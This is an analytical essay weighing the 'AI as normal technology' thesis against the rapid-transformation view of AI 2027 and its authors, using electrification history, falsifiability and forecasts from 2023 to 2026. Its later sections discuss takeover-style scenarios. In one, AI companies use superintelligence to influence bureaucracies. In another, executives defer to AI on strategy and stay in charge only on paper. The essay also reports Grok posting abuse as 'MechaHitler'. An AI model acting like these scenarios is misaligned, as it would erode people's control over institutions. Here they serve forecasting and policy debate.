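# AI as normal technology: its testable predictions and the evidence from 2023 to 2026

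## What the normal-technology thesis is and how a thesis like it can be tested

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the normal-technology thesis in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published on 14 April 2025. They put artificial intelligence in the same class as electricity and the internet. They expect its large effects to take decades, because people, firms and laws adapt slowly, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

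A Knight Institute symposium on AI and democratic freedoms determined when the essay came out, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. But many readers took the essay for a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks earlier by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which AI soon takes over AI research. *AI 2027* does represent the main rival, the rapid-transformation view that AI will soon speed up its own development and change the world within about a decade.

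Narayanan and Kapoor call their title a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and say that comparing it to a humanlike mind does little to explain its effects. They predict that this will stay true for the foreseeable future and that the economic effects will come gradually; they offer this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They recommend that governments treat AI like other powerful technologies, building society's capacity to absorb shocks instead of trying to restrict advanced AI to a few actors.

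The mixture makes the thesis harder to test than a plain forecast. *Lab vs. Life*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will not abandon caution and take humans out of the loop. Data can contradict the prediction, but if people choose badly, a defender can always reply that the advice was sound and nobody followed it.

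Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important, although their earlier book and newsletter, both called *AI Snake Oil*, probably encouraged people to see them as skeptics. In the guide, they say their expectations about labor are at the more aggressive end of economists' forecasts. They also expect social effects that nobody can foresee, as happened with cars and social media. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in the essay jumped, Narayanan and Kapoor told new supporters that they had misunderstood the thesis, which predicts slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly. A breakthrough in capabilities would therefore not be a reason to reject the thesis, and a high score on an exam or a coding benchmark is weak evidence for or against it.

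### From a model to a changed firm

Narayanan and Kapoor base the thesis on a distinction between four stages, which they adapted from the classic theory of how innovations spread.

*Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as a language model that can write computer code. *Innovation* turns the method into a product, such as a coding tool that reads a programmer's files, proposes changes and runs the tests. *Adoption* is the decision by a person, team or firm to use the product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use through society, together with the changes in work, firms and law that it requires. For example, a software firm might find that its bottleneck has moved from writing code to checking it. It would then have to change whom it hires, how it divides up work and who is responsible for faults. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide deck for a World Bank talk, uses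 almost the same example, which runs from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and finally to a world of extremely personalized software.

*Deployment* is making a capability available to users, as distinct from the spread of its use. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Yet nearly a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day, according to the guide.

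Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at every stage, meaning causes outside the model that cap how fast anyone can apply it. Products have to become reliable as well as capable, users have to learn new habits, and organizations and laws have to change. The stages also affect one another, since developers learn what to fix by watching people use the product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of trial and improvement because every trial put people at risk. Coding falls somewhere between the two. Second Thoughts notes that believers in fast progress expect AI to master coding in the lab, without lessons from customers, because a computer can check much of a program automatically, and that they think the skills learned there might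 carry over to other work.

### The precedent of the electric motor

The expectation that change will take decades rests largely on the history of *general-purpose technologies*, which improve for a long time, find uses in many products and industries, and gain much of their value from further inventions that other people build around them. Steam power, electricity and computing appear on nearly every economist's list. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since some authors include lasers and flexible manufacturing. The dependence on further inventions matters most for the thesis, because it means that a firm that buys the technology and changes nothing else may gain very little.

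Electrification is the standard example. Before it, a single water wheel or steam engine drove a whole factory. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the job called for. The shafts also turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and an engine breakdown could halt production throughout the factory.

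Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell power. For years, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later, engineers split the machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. Owners could get rid of the shafts only when each machine got its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then build on one floor, with lighter walls, and place machines in the order of the work. David and Wright add that a firm could now alter one department without stopping the rest.

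American factories took decades to electrify. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) estimates that electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929 their share was about 78 percent, according to Devine's figures. Output per hour of work in manufacturing rose by roughly 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by roughly 72 percent over the next decade.

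David was writing when economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely but raised measured productivity so little. The economist Robert Solow had made a well-known quip about this, and David replied that dynamos, too, had once been "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Narayanan and Kapoor apply this lesson to AI. They stress that factories gained little from electricity until owners redesigned them, and that owners in each industry had to learn by experiment how to do this and how to change their hiring and training.

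But David and Wright do not explain the 1920s by technology alone. The price of electricity fell sharply after about 1914, as large central power plants replaced generators inside factories. War and then legislation cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which changed how firms hired and used workers. Many owners also had good reason to delay replacing old plants that still worked. In the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Tim Harford suggests that some may have struggled to imagine a factory arranged around electric power.

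A more serious challenge comes from Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*. They asked whether electricity was slow to raise productivity or only slow to become cheap. Using American data from 1890 to 1940, they compared industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. Near the plants, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in output per worker by 1900. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, they found the familiar long lag. They conclude that productivity rose quickly wherever power was cheap, even though the national gains were slow.

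Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, reaches a compatible result using records of individual factories in North Carolina. Electricity served 5 percent of the state's textile producers in 1905 and 83 percent in 1926. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Those that did not electrify tended to have already invested in water power, or to belong to partnerships and single owners, who may have found it harder to raise capital. Factories more than 30 kilometers from a hydropower plant were also less likely to electrify.

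How good a precedent electrification is for AI depends on which explanation of the delay is right. If factory owners mainly lacked cheap current, it is a weak precedent, because a new AI model is available to anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. Four years after Edison began selling power, 250 of the first practical motors were running in American cities, whereas chatbots had hundreds of millions of users within three years. If owners mainly lacked a new way of running a factory, the precedent is much better. There is some evidence for both explanations. Fiszbein and colleagues, relying mostly on censuses taken ten years apart, find that firms changed their equipment and their mix of workers within ten years of electricity's arrival. That is fast compared with the forty years in the usual story but slow compared with the timeline in *AI 2027*. David (1989), a longer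 version of the dynamo paper, warned that its comparison with computers would have many limitations if anyone took it very literally.

### What a test would look like

An analogy can make a thesis plausible, but a test must be able to show that the thesis is false. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic account of this requirement in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957). As a student in Vienna, he noticed that admirers of the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation everywhere. Adler's theory could explain a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and, equally well, a man who dies trying to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a certain amount, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If they had found no bending, the theory would have been refuted.

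Popper called such predictions risky, meaning that they would probably fail if the theory behind them were false. In his view, the more outcomes a theory rules out, the better it is. He also described how people rescue a failed theory by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption after the fact, but the theory then no longer rules anything out.

By Popper's standard, the core of the normal-technology thesis is hard to test because it rules out very little, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly admit. In the guide they write that this core, the long causal chain from a capability to its effects on society, strikes many readers as "almost tautological", and they call it "a very weak claim". The timescale of "decades" is also vague, since the count could start with the first neural networks or with ChatGPT. But they have also tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal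 technology, and these more specific claims, such as how fast AI spreads into medicine and law, do rule out some outcomes. They concede that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

Popper held that a theory can be refuted or survive for now, but that evidence never positively supports it. Norton sets out this position and traces its decline in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. Popper's method is hard to apply to a claim about decades, because hardly any single year could refute it. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable an observation is on one view divided by how probable it is on the rival view, allows for degrees of support. If hospitals and courts handed their decisions over to AI within a year or two of some new model, that would count heavily against the normal-technology thesis, because it would be very improbable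 on that thesis and much less so on the rapid-transformation view. An observation that is about equally probable on both views has a ratio near one and, however striking, should not change anyone's mind about which view is right.

Much of the evidence is weak in this way. Suppose national productivity statistics barely move in a given year. The normal-technology thesis implies this result, but the opposing view is also compatible with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports the opposing argument that today's productivity figures are weak evidence about later systems that could solve the problems of their own deployment. This may be true, but it postpones the test until such systems exist, a kind of move Popper distrusted. Because Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their forecasts, any likelihood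 ratio can only be a rough judgment, such as "much more likely on this view" or "about the same on both".

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without an AI tool, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the tool, at least for those people and tasks. A field experiment makes the same comparison in people's ordinary jobs, where conditions are more realistic but researchers have less control over who actually uses the tool. A survey can show how many people say they use AI, how often and for what, but it cannot show by itself that AI changed their work.

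Narayanan matches a kind of evidence to each stage: benchmarks for invention, experiments on how much a product helps its users for innovation, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later adaptation. People tend to make mistakes when they treat evidence about one stage as proof about another. For example, an experiment in which programmers finish tasks sooner with a coding tool shows that the tool helps with those tasks, but not whether their employers have reorganized work to use the saved time.

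## What the thesis commits its authors to

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that both the benefits and the harms of AI come from its use, so faster progress in the models does not weaken their argument. A critic has to challenge the limits they describe on how fast AI can be put to use, and ask which of them a much better model would remove.

### The speed limits

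Of the limits on how fast AI is adopted, the risk of serious errors has the most evidence behind it. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues compiled about 50 cases in which institutions used software to predict what would happen to a person, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and to help decide how to treat them. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. Few used newer machine-learning methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

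"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly in high-consequence tasks, meaning those where errors can do serious harm. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why institutions are careful about adopting AI. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, found the tool accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its input variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore relying partly on the doctors' own conclusion, which isn't available before anyone has made the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such mistakes are hard to catch in complex models with many variables. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add their own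 checks.

In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander calls this evidence a relic of the 2010s. Hospitals had to buy and install a sepsis predictor, whereas doctors and lawyers can now consult a chatbot without asking their institutions. The criticism is fair, since the sample provides little evidence about tools that individuals adopt on their own. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, so Alexander's examples do not yet contradict the prediction, though they would if doctors stopped checking the chatbot's answers.

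Another speed limit is that AI has to learn things nobody has written down. Much of what an organization knows lies in habits and unwritten rules, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI products to improve by trial within each sector and, for complex work, within each organization. Firms may refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, or privacy law may forbid it, so lessons from one firm may not help the next. Some knowledge does not exist yet. Someone has to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn whether it works, and societies limit how fast they allow that.

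Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked Narayanan whether training in easier settings would make this slow learning unnecessary. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, their conversation, appeared in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. An AI might practice on games, code and simulations, where data is plentiful and mistakes do no harm, and then need only a little experience of the real task. Alexander makes a similar point about driving. Self-driving cars needed decades, but a teenager learns in a few months of irregular practice. The loop may therefore be long only because today's AI needs far more examples than a person does, and Alexander sees no reason why that should stay true.

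This objection seriously weakens the idea of a fixed speed limit, because the number of examples a system needs can be measured and could fall. Narayanan accepts part of the objection, telling Cotra that a long delay is the most likely outcome but "not logically required".

A test score can also miss what Narayanan and Kapoor call the *capability-reliability gap*, the difference between being able to do a task and doing it dependably. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself, completes 70 percent of the tasks in a test. If it succeeds every time on the same 70 percent, a firm can hand it those tasks and keep the rest. If it fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, the firm can hardly leave it alone with anything, even though its score is the same.

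Narayanan used this example in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, which the newsletter published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His group had collected ten to twelve measures of reliability, covering whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, and can tell that it has failed, and whether people can recover from its failures. Across models that three leading AI companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

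Cotra suspects instead that the gap exists because models lack one or two particular abilities, chiefly noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples, and that reliability will follow quickly once those abilities reach human level. Slow gains up to mid-2026 are not evidence against her view, because she also allows for them until models gain the missing abilities. The question matters because Narayanan's keynote lists reliability, along with regulation and unwritten professional knowledge, among the barriers that nobody will solve in the lab. That is plausible for regulation but unproven for reliability, which is at least partly a property of the model and so might be improved there.

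Benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models, are a poor guide to how much AI will change professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well. Preparing a court filing is harder to score than sorting legal requests by subject, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy, whereas each request has a right answer. Automating court filings would also change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor generalize that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. They prefer studies in which professionals use a finished product under realistic conditions, and they wrote in 2025 that these studies usually found modest gains.

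"AI as Normal Technology" also criticizes forecasts that measure AI progress by exam performance. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040, but that is very little evidence about whether people will have lost jobs to AI by then.

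Some limits would remain even if a model were perfectly reliable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. Medical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up steps that were not bottlenecks, because earlier software had already achieved most of the possible gains there.

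They have since turned this last idea into a model of office work. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan divided such work into three parts that each take roughly a third of the effort: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and answering for it. An AI that made execution ten times faster would cut total effort from 100 hours to 70. Even an AI that made execution instant would cut it only to about 67, so output per hour could rise by at most half. Narayanan adds that deciding and delivering have, if anything, expanded to fill the time saved.

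The arithmetic depends on the assumption that AI stays out of the other two thirds. Mounk asked why firms built around AI from the start could not hand more of the judgment to it as well, and Narayanan replied that many critics who accept his timescale disagree with him on this point. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues firmly that better models alone will not overcome the resistance of the outer layers.

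The speed-limit argument also has a limited scope. In a May essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well society prepares. The original essay also leaves out military AI. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would therefore be relevant to their views about safety, but it would be weak evidence about how fast AI changes the economy.

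### The commitments

Narayanan and Kapoor made their checkable claims in several texts. Two of the most precise are in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement they wrote with three of the *AI 2027* authors for Asterisk in late 2025. In the table, a claim is vague if nobody could name the date or figure at which it would have failed, and otherwise risky in Popper's sense.

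| Commitment | Source and date | What to observe | Risky or vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large economic and social effects take decades | Knight First Amendment Institute essay, April 2025 | Output per hour, employment, the way firms organize work | Vague: no starting date and no size of effect |
| Slow diffusion stays the norm in high-consequence tasks | Knight First Amendment Institute essay, April 2025 | Whether hospitals, courts and insurers let modern AI decide without review, and how soon after it becomes capable | Risky, although "slow" has no number |
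| A growing share of work consists of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it | Knight First Amendment Institute essay, April 2025 | How people spend working hours, and how much AI output nobody supervises | Mostly vague: a direction without a rate |
| The world in 2027 looks "pretty much like the world in 2025" | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, September 2025 | Jobs, growth and institutions at the end of 2027 | Firm date, loose wording |
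| People outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Asterisk, late 2025 | Comparisons of AI with skilled people across whole jobs, up to 2075 | Very risky, although "many" has no number |
| AI takes much longer than ten years to become dependable enough for settings that demand high assurance | Asterisk, late 2025 | Error rates of general AI agents in such settings by about 2035 | Risky |
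| Better models alone do not automate deciding and delivering | Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026 | Software firms with nobody specifying the product or answering for it | Risky |
| For now, an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, used for high stakes, automated | Narayanan's keynote, July 2026 | A general agent doing high-stakes work without human checks, and doing it well | Risky today, but "for now" lets it lapse |
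| No milestone in a lab suddenly puts everyone out of work | Narayanan's keynote, July 2026 | Mass job losses soon after a company announces a breakthrough | Risky if "suddenly" means within a year or two |

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The claim about 50 years rules out the most, since it is false if AI surpasses people in nearly every job at any point before 2075. Jobs in which customers simply prefer a human would not save it, because the claim is that people will *outperform* AI. Each year in which AI does not reach that point supports the claim only a little, because the rapid-transformation view also allows for some such years.

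Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise AI through auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it passes a safety threshold, and careful specification of what the AI should do. They do not expect a person to approve every decision, which they think would waste most of the benefit and turn the person into a rubber stamp. They compare this to factories, where people once did the physical work and now program, watch and repair the machines. They predict that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, so a firm that stopped monitoring its AI and prospered would be evidence against them, but a firm that only removed approval steps would not.

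The prediction "pretty much like the world in 2025" is also weaker than it looks, because the *AI 2027* authors expect something similar. They signed the joint statement, if only barely, which says that early 2029 will probably still look basically like the present. An uneventful 2027 would therefore do little to distinguish the two views, but an eventful one would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

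### What changed in 2026

The biggest shift concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The 2025 essay said this might be possible but expected automation to increase gradually, without a distinct moment when it happened. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to achieving it. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose that it happened within the next year, and he called it achievable in the lab.

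He still denies that much would follow for most people. In the keynote he separates recursive self-improvement from humanlike AI, from AI that transforms the economy and from superintelligence, and says that none of them implies any of the others. A system might merely generate hundreds of small changes to a model's design, test them automatically and keep what works, which he regards as a glorified version of existing methods. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers whose ideas feed into AI would be very different.

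Yet in the same keynote Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as the example. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the important bottlenecks lie outside the model. If self-improvement can create a discontinuity in the economy, some of those bottlenecks must be weaker than he says. Perhaps he only means to admit that he could be wrong, but the condition also narrows the thesis from a prediction about the future to a description that holds only until a discontinuity occurs.

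Narayanan has become more definite about timing. The essay gave a timescale of decades, whereas in the keynote he says that people will have fundamentally reorganized work a couple of decades from now. He also says that the last stage, in which firms and institutions adapt, has not really begun even in software engineering. This puts the large effects sometime in the 2040s, which is better than no date. But the starting point could move, because a defender in 2035 could say that the last stage, which takes decades, has only just begun.

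Narayanan now agrees with people who say that artificial general intelligence is already here, if they mean that existing models could transform the economy once people remove the barriers to using them. This makes the thesis easier to test. If today's models are already good enough, nobody can blame slow effects on weak models, and rapid effects from the same models would mean the forecast was wrong.

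In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses from AI. But in 2026, Narayanan offered translation as a striking case of stable employment, despite AI having been close to human quality for nearly a decade. Both claims fit the thesis, the first as an exception and the second as an illustration, so neither claim was much of a test of it.

### What would count against them

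In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan named several conditions under which the thesis would fail, all more concrete than anything in the essay. He would count it as strong evidence against the idea of a speed limit if AI could transfer much of what it learns in games to open-ended tasks, or if developers could make simulations realistic enough to stand in for the real world. He would be most convinced by an experiment that developed a real-world ability mostly in a lab, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

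Cotra then asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. It would mean that money and computing power had made agents reliable, and at the time he had seen nothing to suggest that they could do so without new innovations. He also said his evaluation would change significantly if a general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights out of the box, well enough that people wanted to use it. Half a dozen barriers would have fallen within a year or two, and he would want to understand how that happened.

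The last condition concerns AI companies. Cotra imagined looking inside them and finding that they were rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas, letting it work at the level of a team leader, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

The joint statement adds the concept of *strong AGI*, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything they do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy it within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They think the framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrives more slowly, but its arrival in, say, 2045 would still falsify their claim that people will outperform AI in many jobs for 50 years.

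Some of these conditions are more useful tests than others. Strong AGI would be decisive, but the test would be unnecessary by the time everyone agreed that it had arrived. Deference inside companies would come earlier, but outsiders see little of it. Transfer from simulations is hard to judge because, as Cotra notes, outsiders do not know what a model trained on. The shopping agent is the best test because anyone can try one, and the result could be known years before any large effect on the economy.

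If AI can reliably book a flight by the end of 2029, that would count against the normal-technology thesis more strongly than failure would count for it. The joint statement says that neither side would be very surprised by failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal-technology thesis gives success a 5 percent chance and the rapid-transformation view gives it 30 percent. Failure would then be about 1.4 times as probable on the normal-technology thesis (95 percent against 70), which is weak evidence, while success would be six times as probable on the rapid-transformation view. People who cite each clumsy AI agent as support for Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore overstating the evidence.

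### Can the thesis fail?

Critics can use Narayanan and Kapoor's own words to make a serious case that the thesis is unfalsifiable. The two say their essay states a worldview rather than defending a proposition. They call the core of the thesis "almost tautological" and say it consists of the causal framework, not any specific impact AI might have. They tell readers that a new breakthrough should not increase doubts about the thesis. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2035 or 2045 will look like, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. Alexander complains that his side could not get them to commit to any probability of transformative AI by any date. He had to guess, from their comparison with the gap between industrialization and electrification, that they meant something like 50 to 100 years.

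The thesis also has answers to evidence that seems to contradict it. If hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, that is deployment rather than diffusion. If a model passes a hard benchmark, the benchmark was a poor measure of the work. If AI automates a large group of tasks, their value falls and people move to others, so the point at which AI can do everything valuable moves further away. If companies hand control to AI and disaster follows, they ignored the advice. Each answer is reasonable by itself, and some are surely right, but together they make the thesis compatible with a great many outcomes.

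Narayanan replies that forecasters have confused being testable with being precise. In his view, they want questions with a clear yes or no answer, so they narrow them until they no longer matter, as happened with the exam-based definition of parity. He proposes testing whole worldviews instead. Each side would set out its perspective, the two would choose a set of indicators and predictions, and people would gather the data and judge which perspective fits better. He says the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI is too loose for a forecasting site, but people can still test it with more work and some human judgment.

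This argument has considerable merit. Historians and economists judge broad theories in much the same way, and several weak observations can add up to strong evidence if they are reasonably independent. Narayanan and Kapoor also deserve credit for consistency, because they declined to treat the disappointment over GPT-5 as evidence for their thesis.

But judging a bundle of indicators works only if people settle on the bundle beforehand. Otherwise each side can give the most weight to the indicators that favor it. Narayanan and Kapoor have published many indicators but no rule for combining them, so nobody knows how many would have to go against the thesis to refute it. The guide also observes that each side grows more certain of its own interpretation as evidence about the spread of AI accumulates. The original essay says that the differences between the worldviews are unlikely to be "empirically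 resolved", though Narayanan told Cotra that same month that such claims were testable.

The advice about breakthroughs is too sweeping by their own standards. A model that wins a mathematics contest should not affect the thesis. But a model that became reliable through computing power alone, or learned to drive entirely in simulation, would also be a breakthrough, and Narayanan has said that either would count against him. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

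The charge of unfalsifiability therefore holds for the framework but not for most of the predictions. The claim that there are four stages would still be true if invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion all happened within five years. *AI 2027* could include the same causal chain and still predict that powerful AI will shorten every stage. The disagreement is about how long the stages take, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made claims about that which could prove false. Finding the framework obvious is not a reason to believe that the process will take decades.

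To make the test sharper, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early-warning system that shows when agents are capable enough to transform a particular field. In their view, reaching that threshold would be necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient, and they say it would put much more strain on their claims about barriers outside the technology. It would then be useful to measure how long the field takes to change. For example, if accounting firms still worked in much the same way five years after agents became capable of most bookkeeping, that would suggest the speed limits are real. If most firms had reorganized within a year or two, the limits would seem to have had little effect.

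## The case for faster change, and where the two views predict the same things

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics would grant that accounting firms may take years to reorganize, but deny that this matters much. On the rapid-transformation view, the large effects begin wherever AI takes hold first, and the typical firm or hospital may play little part in that.

### The boldest adopters

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative institutions, but the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. He points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the summer of 2025, X released an update that apparently nobody had tested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. If people feared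 small errors enough to delay a technology for decades, they would probably have behaved differently.

Alexander also thinks institutions have trouble keeping language models out because the models are general and, in some ways, humanlike. A lawyer can question a chatbot much as she would question a paralegal, and many people use chatbots at work against company policy. Alexander cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures are good evidence that institutions cannot keep AI out, but they do little to show that medicine or law has changed, because they include people who barely use AI.

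Alexander replies that hours of use are a bad measure of how much a technology matters, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, journalists noticed that the odd formula behind them matched what several chatbots suggested. The government denies that it used AI, but a staffer could have got the formula from a chatbot in one session. I think Alexander is right that a single use can matter enormously. But then the number of doctors who have tried a chatbot isn't a good measure either, and both sides would have to look at which decisions AI changed.

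One of Alexander's footnotes has the same problem. Responding to an experiment that had just found that AI tools slowed programmers down, he argues that if AI with negative value spreads this fast, people will adopt useful AI even faster. He may be right, but if people eagerly adopt a tool that slows them down, fast adoption doesn't show that a tool is useful.

I find Alexander's argument about who needs to adopt AI early the hardest part of his case to answer. He names three groups: the AI companies themselves, governments and militaries. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their newest models. If those models speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, he argues, the companies can use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. As signs that governments and militaries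 are adopting AI, he cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used it daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. *AI 2027* had not expected such contracts until late 2026. Alexander concedes that factories will be slower to adopt AI because they need robots and new equipment.

Of the three groups, only the AI companies are essential to the case for rapid transformation. Officials who draft memos with a chatbot are using an ordinary office tool, and a signed contract does not show that an army fights differently. The case depends on what happens when AI companies use AI to build better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that technical improvements cannot remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. Alexander expects continuous but very steep growth, which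 he compares to the face of Mount Everest, rather than a sudden jump.

A less dramatic version of the argument does not need superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up further adoption, because AI helps to install AI. Competition between firms and between countries adds pressure. In this version, diffusion would still go through the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but each would take less time than the last.

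### The last job and the first explosion

In a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra uses a distinction from logic to explain why they talk past each other. A universal claim is about every case, while an existential claim is about at least one. The claim that AI has replaced people in every job is universal, so it becomes true only when the most conservative adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, accept the change. The claim that AI has had an explosive consequence somewhere is existential, so one case is enough. Cotra expects that harmful uses may come first, since criminals do not wait for a regulator's approval or for customers to feel comfortable.

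AI might take fifty years to replace the last doctor but five to cause its first catastrophe, so evidence that doctors are slow to adopt it has little bearing on when a catastrophe might happen. Narayanan answered this objection by asking for specific harms. In April 2025 he thought defenders were in a good position against hackers. He agreed that the world is in a terrible position on pandemics, but said that this was true without AI and that nobody knew how much AI adds to the danger. His reply is reasonable, but it does not depend on slow diffusion.

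Cotra also worries that the effects of AI will be *back-loaded*, with little happening for years and then a great deal at once. Companies might use AI almost entirely for research toward superintelligence and put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested. They would not build an excellent personal assistant, for example, because it is hard now and would be easy once they had superintelligence. People outside the companies would then have a few years at most to respond. Narayanan considers this unlikely, because he thinks AI has to learn much of what it needs from being used, and because companies have already had to put more effort into products than they hoped.

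Cotra described a future in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because a firm that did not defer to AI on strategy would lose to firms that did. Narayanan agreed, saying "we're definitely headed for that world". He compared running a firm without deferring to AI to running a company today without the internet, but he expects the change to take decades.

Cotra expects AI's effects to be back-loaded, so a few years of little change are only weak evidence against her view. Narayanan has said that a successful personal assistant would change his evaluation. It would also be a problem for Cotra, who would have to explain why companies bothered to build it.

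### Whether slow uptake is evidence about AI

The blogger oliviahelens goes further than either in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). She argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI is continuous with past technologies" and then to "AI is normal", and that neither step follows. Slow uptake, she argues, is a fact about institutions rather than about the technology they are adopting, so a transformation could be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. She concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

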